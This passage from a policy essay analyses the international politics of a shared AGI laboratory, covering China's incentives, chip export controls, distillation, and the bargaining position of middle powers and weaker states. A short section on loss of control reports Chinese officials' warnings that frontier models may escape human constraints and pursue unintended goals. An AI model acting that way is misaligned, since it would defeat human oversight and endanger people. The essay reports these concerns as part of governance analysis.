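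Export controls don't make a bargain between the two countries easier, though. If both agree about the odds, the controls raise America's break-even share by as much as they lower China's.

### The place MacAskill offers

MacAskill would rather have a coalition of democracies build AGI than a project run by the United Nations. In his note for Forethought, he says one advantage of a coalition is that it would involve fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. One disadvantage is that China would be less likely to take part, which could lead to racing or conflict. He intends his terms for China to reduce that risk without giving it a founder's powers.

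The draft treaty's clearest gesture to Beijing is to leave Taiwan out of the founding group. It invites Taiwan to join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses in APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes China. Beijing has already tolerated a similar arrangement there.

The benefits MacAskill would give China for free include neither frontier chips nor a vote. China could buy the chips only as a paying member, and a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment.

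The plan may also require less of China than it seems to. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to Zhou Li (2026), in a Chinese essay on AI and world order, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the parameters in use times the number of tokens in the training data. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, training K3 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is about a fiftieth of MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷, so China might be able to keep training models like K3 without losing its good standing.

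If these smaller models were worth 10 units to China in the example, its break-even share would fall from 18.5% to 8.5%. But the laboratory would then have a competitor, and the founders would probably lower the limit if Chinese companies got close to the frontier while staying under it. The limit of 10²⁴ that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would require China to stop at once.

### What China has asked for

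Chinese officials have proposed extensive international cooperation on AI, but nothing like a single shared laboratory. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan calls on countries to build digital infrastructure, share open-source technology, agree on safety standards and help poorer states develop their own AI, but it sets no limit on training runs.

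Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. It is based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi Jinping described it as a way to "answer the call of the Global South".

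Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a bid to write the rules, spread technology to China and its friends, and slow the leader down. Even if they are right, the organisation could still help its poorer members. Either way, China has set itself up as a country that gives AI to other countries.

In his keynote speech in Shanghai that July, Xi asked how everyone could have AI while the gap between countries kept widening, and called China a provider of international public goods. He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres for six regional groupings (including the African Union and ASEAN), and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places come to seven or eight per country a year if they are divided evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries.

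Free models are a much larger gift. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, another leading developer, have all published the weights of powerful models, which anyone can run on their own machines. Zhou also says these models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. This spreads Chinese technology and wins goodwill without any treaty. If a single laboratory took over frontier development, China would lose much of its role as a provider and would start receiving benefits that other countries had decided to share. The founders could let it keep some of that role, for instance by passing the developing countries' part of the reserve through the organisation in Shanghai.

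#### Loss of control

A government that feared a catastrophe would need less income to join, and Chinese officials now discuss that fear openly. The clearest statement so far appeared in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. An extract from the essay, published online under the byline Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone.

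Other evidence supports this. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing's latest AI safety framework mentions a possible "self-accelerating trend". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic. In the earlier example, China would have joined without any dividend if joining cut its risk of disaster from 3% to 1%.

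The full Qiushi essay proposes remedies far milder than the danger it describes. Qing wants countries to share tools for detecting risks, respect each state's right to choose how it regulates AI, and build trust by starting with less sensitive work such as disaster relief and public health. The essay's publication in Qiushi shows what the Party is willing to have people read, but it does not amount to a decision to close Chinese laboratories.

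Qing also complains about countries that impose export controls in the name of security and bypass the United Nations to form small clubs. MacAskill's founding group, the United States and eight of its allies and close partners, is such a club. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) had already identified the UN's role as a point of disagreement between the US and Chinese governments. China has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly, so it would have far more influence over a UN laboratory than over MacAskill's.

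At the White House in September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete. He wanted them to draw on each other's strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and to keep AI under human control (Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). But he also spoke of "healthy" competition (Ruberry, *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US*, 2026). Four days later, a foreign ministry spokesman called the new bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Xi's remarks suggest an interest in rules and in better access to American technology, but neither he nor the spokesman suggested that China might give up its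 own frontier programme.

### A promise that others have to keep

Even if Beijing signed an agreement, people elsewhere in China would have to carry it out. One researcher tested this by looking for ways China's political economy could make the plan in *A Narrow Path* fail.

ControlAI's plan relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians and can halt training runs, withdraw licences and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and the government, and they tend to enforce rules in bursts when leaders demand it. The researcher thinks independence is unrealistic there and would ask for competence and outside checks instead. China's civil nuclear industry offers a model, since its regulators belong to the state but work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

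Local officials are a second difficulty, because their careers depend on growth and investment. After Beijing announced a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. The central government had to send its own inspectors. A city that hosts a famous AI company might protect it in the same way.

Companies might also evade the limit themselves by training several models below it on grey-market chips, then merging them into a stronger one. The researcher doubts that a company's staff would prevent this, and cites Pinduoduo, whose shopping app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rival apps.

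A dividend would go to the central government, while local officials and companies would bear much of the loss from a ban. Beijing could pass some of the money on to cities that lost their AI industry, which would give their officials a reason to enforce the ban. The researcher doesn't conclude that a deal with China is hopeless, and thinks the United States and its leading companies may be the larger obstacle at present.

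### When China no longer needs foreign chips

The national government might keep its promise at first and change its mind later. According to the red-team study, a chip-dependent country that breaks the agreement risks losing its supply of advanced chips, its export markets and its reputation, but a self-sufficient country risks much less because it can replace the chips, especially if the other members are slow to punish it. China cannot yet make cutting-edge chips in the quantities it needs, but it is trying to.

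The study gives no numbers, but the earlier example can supply some. In the table, China decides whether to stay in the laboratory, and the dividend it needs to stay depends on what it could achieve by leaving.

| If China leaves | Chance of leading | Value of following | Value of its programme | Dividend needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on foreign chips | 5% | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5% |
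| It makes some of its own | 20% | 12 | 16.6 | 11.6% |
| It makes all it needs | 40% | 15 | 28 | 23% |

A 10% dividend would be generous in the first row but useless in the last. Self-sufficiency would also make China less afraid of being cut off, which would lower the dividend it needed, but not by enough to prevent an overall rise. If China saw a 50% chance of being cut off while dependent and only a 10% chance once self-sufficient, the dividend it needed would still rise from 10% to about 26%.

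MacAskill's ban covers training but not chip manufacturing. China could therefore close its largest training programme, collect its dividend and keep building chip factories, perhaps using the dividend to pay for them. The laboratory could raise the payments as China's alternatives improved, but the other members would then be rewarding China for preparing to leave. They could instead limit chip factories by treaty, but that would mean asking China to give up the industry it regards as its protection against American pressure.

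Nobody knows how long China will remain dependent on inputs the West controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years, though they say an AI model largely wrote that passage. At that rate, between 6% and 25% of the present leverage would remain after 20 years, the length of the superintelligence ban that *A Narrow Path* proposes.

Self-reliance has been explicit Chinese policy for years. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that China needed AI hardware and software under its own control. Later that year, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government that turns away chips its own companies want will be at least as wary of depending on a laboratory with an American majority. The companies have been less strict, renting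 Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

### Chips and distillation in late 2026

Washington moved against those rentals on 19 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Those chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need roughly a century to perform the 10²⁷ operations that MacAskill's treaty would allow in a single training run.

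The rule therefore restricts Chinese companies in unlicensed foreign data centres far more tightly than his treaty would, and it gives China nothing in return. These companies can still use several separate data centres, Chinese-made chips, or American chips already in China, and they can try to buy more American chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export H200-class chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

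People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A yearly cycle would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. Both estimates are early guesses, made when the rule was a week old, and the Moonshot estimate assumes the worst case.

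The other pressure comes from American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder to distil their models, which means training a weaker model on their answers. Distillation is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. According to The Business Times, Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because these safeguards had improved. The new chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

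How well China could do without a deal depends partly on how much its developers rely on distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model this way, using Western models. Zhou attributes Chinese progress to low-cost, efficient research in China, and notes that K3 came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. If Dodge and Hochberg are closer to the truth, China can follow only while somebody else leads and lets Chinese developers query the best models. A laboratory that went ahead without China and guarded its models well could then leave it far behind. If Zhou is right, China would lose less by refusing a deal.

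The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation matters to at least one leading company. But Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same month, and claims that a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size.

#### Pressure and trust

Suppose the new restrictions cut China's chance of leading in the example from 0.3 to 0.2. Its break-even share then falls from 18.5% to 14%. But the restrictions may also change what China expects from a laboratory in which the United States has most of the votes. If China comes to believe there is a one-in-five chance that the United States would cut it off after it joined, its break-even share rises to 18.75%, slightly higher than before the restrictions.

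The way Washington introduced the rule gives China some reason for that suspicion. BIS (2026) announced it in mid-November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It says the rule was written by the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which was leading the AI talks with China. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese official could reasonably wonder how much notice members of the laboratory would get of a similar change.

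### Money, models or chips

Money is the least useful thing a laboratory could offer China. MacAskill's free share, nearly 0.9%, would pay about $135 million a year at the two American companies' present profits. Xinhua puts the output of China's core AI industries at about $175 billion in 2025, more than a thousand times as much. Even a far larger dividend would help Chinese companies only so much, because the United States often refuses to sell them what they most need.

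Access to the laboratory's models would be worth more, particularly if Chinese models fell nine months behind. But China already has good models that nobody can switch off. The laboratory would also have to worry about distillation, because a member with generous access could use the models' answers to train small, capable models below the treaty's limit and so build a programme of its own. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to monitor Chinese users closely or withhold its best models from them, and either would make the offer less attractive.

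Chips are probably the most valuable offer, because they are scarce and China could use them to run models of its own choosing. China has already bargained for relief from export controls. Under a deal that followed Trump and Xi's 2025 meeting in South Korea, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to more companies' affiliates. In return, China suspended new controls on its exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, and promised general licences for several other materials, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Neither side paid the other, and each could restore its controls if the deal broke down.

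Chips are also the most dangerous offer. Suppose the laboratory's members sold China 300,000 H200s to run models in hospitals, factories and ministries. If China then left the agreement and used all the chips for training at 40% of their top speed, it could complete 10²⁷ operations in about 97 days. Washington would know this from the day of the sale and might keep a national programme ready in case China left. China would have reason to suspect such a programme, and the race could resume before either side had broken the agreement.

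In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower can trust the leader to keep sharing benefits only while the follower could still return to the race. A large stock of chips would give China that ability, so the benefit of the chips is hard to separate from the risk. Chips that could never train a frontier model would worry Washington less, but they would also give China less protection if the other members stopped honouring the deal.

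The red-team study suggests selling China advanced chips with built-in mechanisms to keep their use safe. The mechanisms might stop thousands of chips from working together on one training run. China would have to trust that they did nothing else. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

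Renting would be safer for the United States than selling. If the chips stayed in data centres outside China, their owners could check what Chinese companies were doing and cut them off if they began a forbidden training run. The November rule restricts this kind of access, so Washington could offer it simply by granting licences. China would want assurance that Washington couldn't withdraw the licences during an unrelated dispute. A third country could host the data centres and promise to disconnect Chinese users only for a proven violation. Malaysia and Singapore would be natural candidates, but the November rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to either.

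## Middle powers, weaker states and the value of their consent

A dividend is most persuasive to a country that would do badly without the agreement. The United States and China can each fall back on a national programme, but most other countries would have to keep buying AI from American and Chinese companies. That supply proved unreliable in June 2026, when an American order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time and had to suspend the models for everyone.

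An episode like this makes the laboratory more attractive only if the laboratory would be a safer supplier. Suppose the laboratory's income is 100 units, foreign AI is worth 1 unit to a country, and the country sees a 30% chance of losing it. Staying out of the laboratory is then worth 0.7. Access to a laboratory that Washington could switch off just as easily would also be worth 0.7, so the country would gain only the dividend by joining. If the laboratory's rules cut the risk to 10%, access would be worth 0.9. The extra 0.2 is worth as much as a guaranteed dividend of 0.2% of the laboratory's income.

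### Countries that supply the chip industry

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would give up little AI development under MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, the processors that train AI models. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need more than three years to reach the limit. They would pass Hausenloy and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ in about 29 hours. A ban at that lower limit would therefore stop work these countries already do. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, by its government's count, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China.

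These countries have more to lose as suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and German firms make essential parts for those machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung share most of the market for high-bandwidth memory with the American firm Micron. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

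Money would buy little of this leverage. If MacAskill's eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, each would receive about $280 million a year at the two American companies' present profits, and would have to invest to get it. ASML alone made €7.6 billion in profit in 2024. A single laboratory would also replace several competing developers with one dominant customer, which could push for lower prices.

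The governments would probably care more about access, votes and military protection. A newsletter post for Forethought recommends that allies keep supplying the United States with chips in exchange for letting their companies and armed forces use American models on terms comparable to those for American companies and forces. Superintelligence might let the United States manage without these suppliers, so the post also suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centres. Under MacAskill's plan, founders would already have a kill switch.

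Taiwan has the strongest position in the supply chain because its company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, in only a few plants. Its diplomatic position is the weakest, since most governments don't recognise it as a state and China claims it. Many Taiwanese see the factories as protection, because the world would suffer if a war destroyed them. Cheaper equity in return for new factories abroad would give Taiwan income but remove part of the reason for others to defend it. Taiwan would value a promise of American protection far more than a dividend, but China would want the laboratory's founders to leave out that promise above all others.

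### Countries with AI companies or large funds

Britain, France and Canada have strong researchers and some AI companies. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, while Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. A ban would mainly end these countries' hopes of reaching the frontier, rather than any success they already have there.

The Gulf states have less research but a lot of money. Abu Dhabi funds already own shares in OpenAI, and Qatari funds own shares in Anthropic, so a ban that ended those companies' frontier work would cost the Gulf states money too. They could reasonably ask to exchange their shares for equity in the laboratory. A dividend on top of that would do little to persuade governments that are already rich. They have been bargaining for chips and the right to host data centres, and would still want both as members.

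Many of these governments most want AI that no foreign government can withdraw, but analysts disagree about how to get it. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that full independence is unattainable and that middle powers would gain more influence by forming partnerships around their different strengths. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly urges Britain and Canada to work together on deploying AI. A government that followed this advice would lose little by signing the ban, provided it could rely on the laboratory's models, but one that wanted its own frontier model would have to abandon the project.

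#### A joint programme

No middle power could afford such a project alone, so most proposals involve a group. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint*, explains that members can share the large fixed cost of training a model, and each can then run the finished model on its own machines. The article also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the partnership, since it includes people who grew up in Europe or Canada and now work in California.

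Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, gives a much more detailed and discouraging estimate. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

| Expense | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Computing power before the new data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
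| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht admits that his numbers might be off by a lot. The total averages $125 billion a year, roughly three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending would pass that figure within a year if it kept growing at its recent rate. Leicht told Tom Reed in an interview that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the programme's cost. If everything went well, the programme might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. Leicht thinks the likeliest members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security.

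Governments are offering far less than these sums. Brookings estimates that even a narrower programme for robots and industry would need several hundred billion dollars, against the tens of billions that European and national funds could plausibly provide. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centres with at most €10 billion of public money. European countries have since agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab, which is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). That is about a four-hundredth of Leicht's estimate. On 3 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European companies would cooperate on AI projects, and Macron said Europe could win the race (Hürriyet Daily News' *8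 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

The same arithmetic shows why such a programme would have to be about security. Suppose a coalition has a 5% chance of leading, leading is worth 60 units to it and following 6, and the programme costs 5. The programme is then worth 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 6 − 5 = 3.7 units, less than the 6 the coalition would get by buying foreign AI. It would make sense only if the coalition saw more than a 38% chance of losing foreign AI altogether, and if its own models could fully replace it.

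By signing the ban, the coalition would therefore give up an expensive form of insurance. A dividend pays members only while the agreement holds, but they want insurance in case it fails. A better replacement would be a copy of a recent model that members could run on their own machines, which would still work if the laboratory cut them off. But the copy would soon be outdated, and the laboratory would have to trust members not to build on it.

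### Countries with neither

A weaker state has no programme to close and few companies to compensate, but it would still have to pay to monitor its data centres and enforce the rules. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, expects these costs to be hardest on small countries and wants richer members to share them. With that help, a modest dividend could well be enough to persuade a weaker state to join. Malawi would gain more than the United States under MacAskill's formula, relative to the size of each economy.

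Even so, these countries' leaders have been asking for other things. At the Special Summit on AI Safety that Barbados hosted in November 2026, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Participants proposed regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic amount of computing power. A laboratory could provide such pools without much risk if it kept each one small and barred large training runs. But that ban would be hard to reconcile with letting countries build AI on their own terms, because outsiders would have written it.

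#### Benefits and dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit-sharing may preserve the inequality it is meant to reduce. Developing countries want control over AI and economies that can produce it, while the leading states may offer benefits to win allies, much as they use foreign aid. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to global health, where poorer countries have given researchers access to genetic resources but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could also pressure a poorer country to change unrelated policies by threatening to withdraw benefits.

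The ban makes this criticism stronger, because it would turn a present weakness into a legal obligation. In 1960 South Korea was about as poor as Ghana. It would have seemed to lose nothing by signing a treaty that paid it never to make advanced electronics, but its companies now make much of the memory that AI depends on. A weaker state that accepts a small permanent dividend may be giving up something worth much more. It should at least ask for a time limit or a share that grows with its economy.

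The best reply is that these countries would be dependent anyway. Without a laboratory, they would buy AI from companies that owe them nothing and can cut them off without notice, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers. Shares in the laboratory would at least pay them more if AI made its owners rich, and a treaty could make the shares harder to cancel than an aid budget. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a moral basis for sharing the gains, arguing that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They treat this as separate from a right to a say in how the technology is governed.

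Wiaterek and Snoeij want a settlement to provide more than money. They suggest that a country such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, could use its market to demand both frontier models and the means to develop its own. Votes would also help smaller countries. If the 10% of equity that MacAskill reserves for countries in good standing carried votes, and those countries voted together, they could supply most of the 15 percentage points that the United States needs to reach a two-thirds majority. The United States would then have a reason to keep them content after they had signed.

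### What the agreement gets in return

The main thing a weaker state can offer is a refusal to host AI research that the treaty forbids. Companies could move that research to a country that hadn't joined, and a few experienced researchers who settled there could make its programme much more dangerous. MIRI still thinks an agreement could work without every country, because a state outside it could not train frontier models without advanced chips. If the United States, China and their close allies controlled the supply of these chips, nobody else could make up-to-date AI hardware.

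The laboratory would therefore lose little at first by going without a weaker state's consent, but this would not last indefinitely. A country with 1,000 chips like Jupiter's would need about 80 years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. If better methods halved the computing power needed for an equally capable model every year, then after ten years the same chips could train one in about a month. The laboratory would then badly want inspectors in countries it could previously ignore, so it has reason to start paying those countries early.

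The chip suppliers' consent is valuable immediately, because without the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, the founders could not easily stop new chips from reaching a state that refused to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* anticipates that its governing council may later add states with this kind of leverage, but warns that too many members would slow decisions.

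Broad membership would also give the ban legitimacy. The United States and China could enforce a limit on everyone else by themselves, but it would look like a cartel, and governments that saw it that way would be less willing to report smugglers or extradite researchers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the Barbados summit that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

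### Could a coalition move the leaders?

In the arrangements described so far, the leading states offer benefits in return for other states' consent. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* instead proposes a way for other countries to make the leaders stop. It assumes that a middle power that does nothing to stop them must make a "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with one leader and hoping to keep its sovereignty if that leader wins. Under the proposal, middle powers would sign a treaty against superintelligence, stop exporting AI hardware to countries outside it, and refuse to import those countries' AI services. Penalties would rise in steps, from sanctions to complete economic isolation, as an outsider's research became more dangerous. In extreme cases members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

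The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. Rich allies could easily meet the economic condition. Rasmussen (2026), in *After the Rupture*, proposes an alliance of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which together have about 30% of the world's output but only about 9% of its people. To meet the population condition, they would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The treaty would therefore give large poorer countries bargaining power that the laboratory's founders would not give them.

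In the two-state example, suppose the allies close their markets to both leaders, and the values of leading and following each fall by 30%. The American break-even share drops from 36.5% to about 22.5%, and China's from 18.5% to about 10%. Together, the two would then need less than a third of the laboratory's income, instead of 55%. A complete boycott would make an agreement much easier to afford, although each state would still need a share of the income to join.

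The coalition could also side with one leader against the other. The Forethought post argues that American allies should have a credible option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington denies them frontier AI. This might win them access, but it would not help much in persuading both leaders to join a laboratory, because it would raise China's break-even share by as much as it lowered America's. A threat to isolate whichever leader refuses is more useful, and it would be strongest once the other had joined.

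#### Whether the threats are believable

Institut Jacques Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) counts 67 critical products for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the European Union, and 41 for which China does. Europe could hurt both countries by withholding these products, but they include insulin and medical technology. It is hard to imagine a European government withholding insulin from Americans in a dispute over the size of a training run, and the US government knows that. Restricting chipmaking equipment would be a more believable threat, though it would take effect slowly.

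The United States could also deal with its allies one at a time. Besides threatening them, it could offer the first defector new data centres and guaranteed access to its models. If each of Rasmussen's seven members had a 90% chance of resisting, there would be a 48% chance that all seven did. The coalition could survive losing some members, but not the European Union, which is home to ASML. Heavy penalties for leaving would help, if governments were willing to agree to them.

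Japan, South Korea and the European Union already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that works on secure supply chains for AI. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter that would bar countries from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. It isn't publicly known whether the department sent the letter. The main target seems to be China's cooperation organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of allies too.

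Leicht's idea of a "coercion shield" is more plausible because it requires less. Members of his joint programme would withhold chipmaking machines and materials only if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling them chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby on their side, and the American government would not have to close any frontier programme. By the same logic, allies could probably use their supplies to win votes in a laboratory that the leaders already wanted, and reliable access to it, but forcing the leaders to want one would be much harder.

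Timing also limits the threat. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* concedes that even complete isolation may fail once a leading power thinks superintelligence is close, because it would accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. A boycott works by reducing what the winner can sell, but a winner that expected to dominate the world would not be counting on sales. The coalition would therefore have to act while the danger still seemed remote to many of its members' voters.

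### Who has signed so far

Middle powers have begun to act together, but their joint steps so far are not binding. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, independent testing, and publication of non-sensitive results.

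The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), though Bessent joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Two weeks later, in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. By contrast, Trump had gathered leading executives in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

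The six governments signed the Paris Call without being paid, which suggests that they care about safety and influence apart from any dividend. But signing required almost nothing of them, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept in return for a ban. Of the six, only Canada and the Netherlands are among MacAskill's nine founders. Together the six have about 7% of the world's output and less than 2% of its people. The proposed coalition would need 20% of each before it began to pressure anyone.
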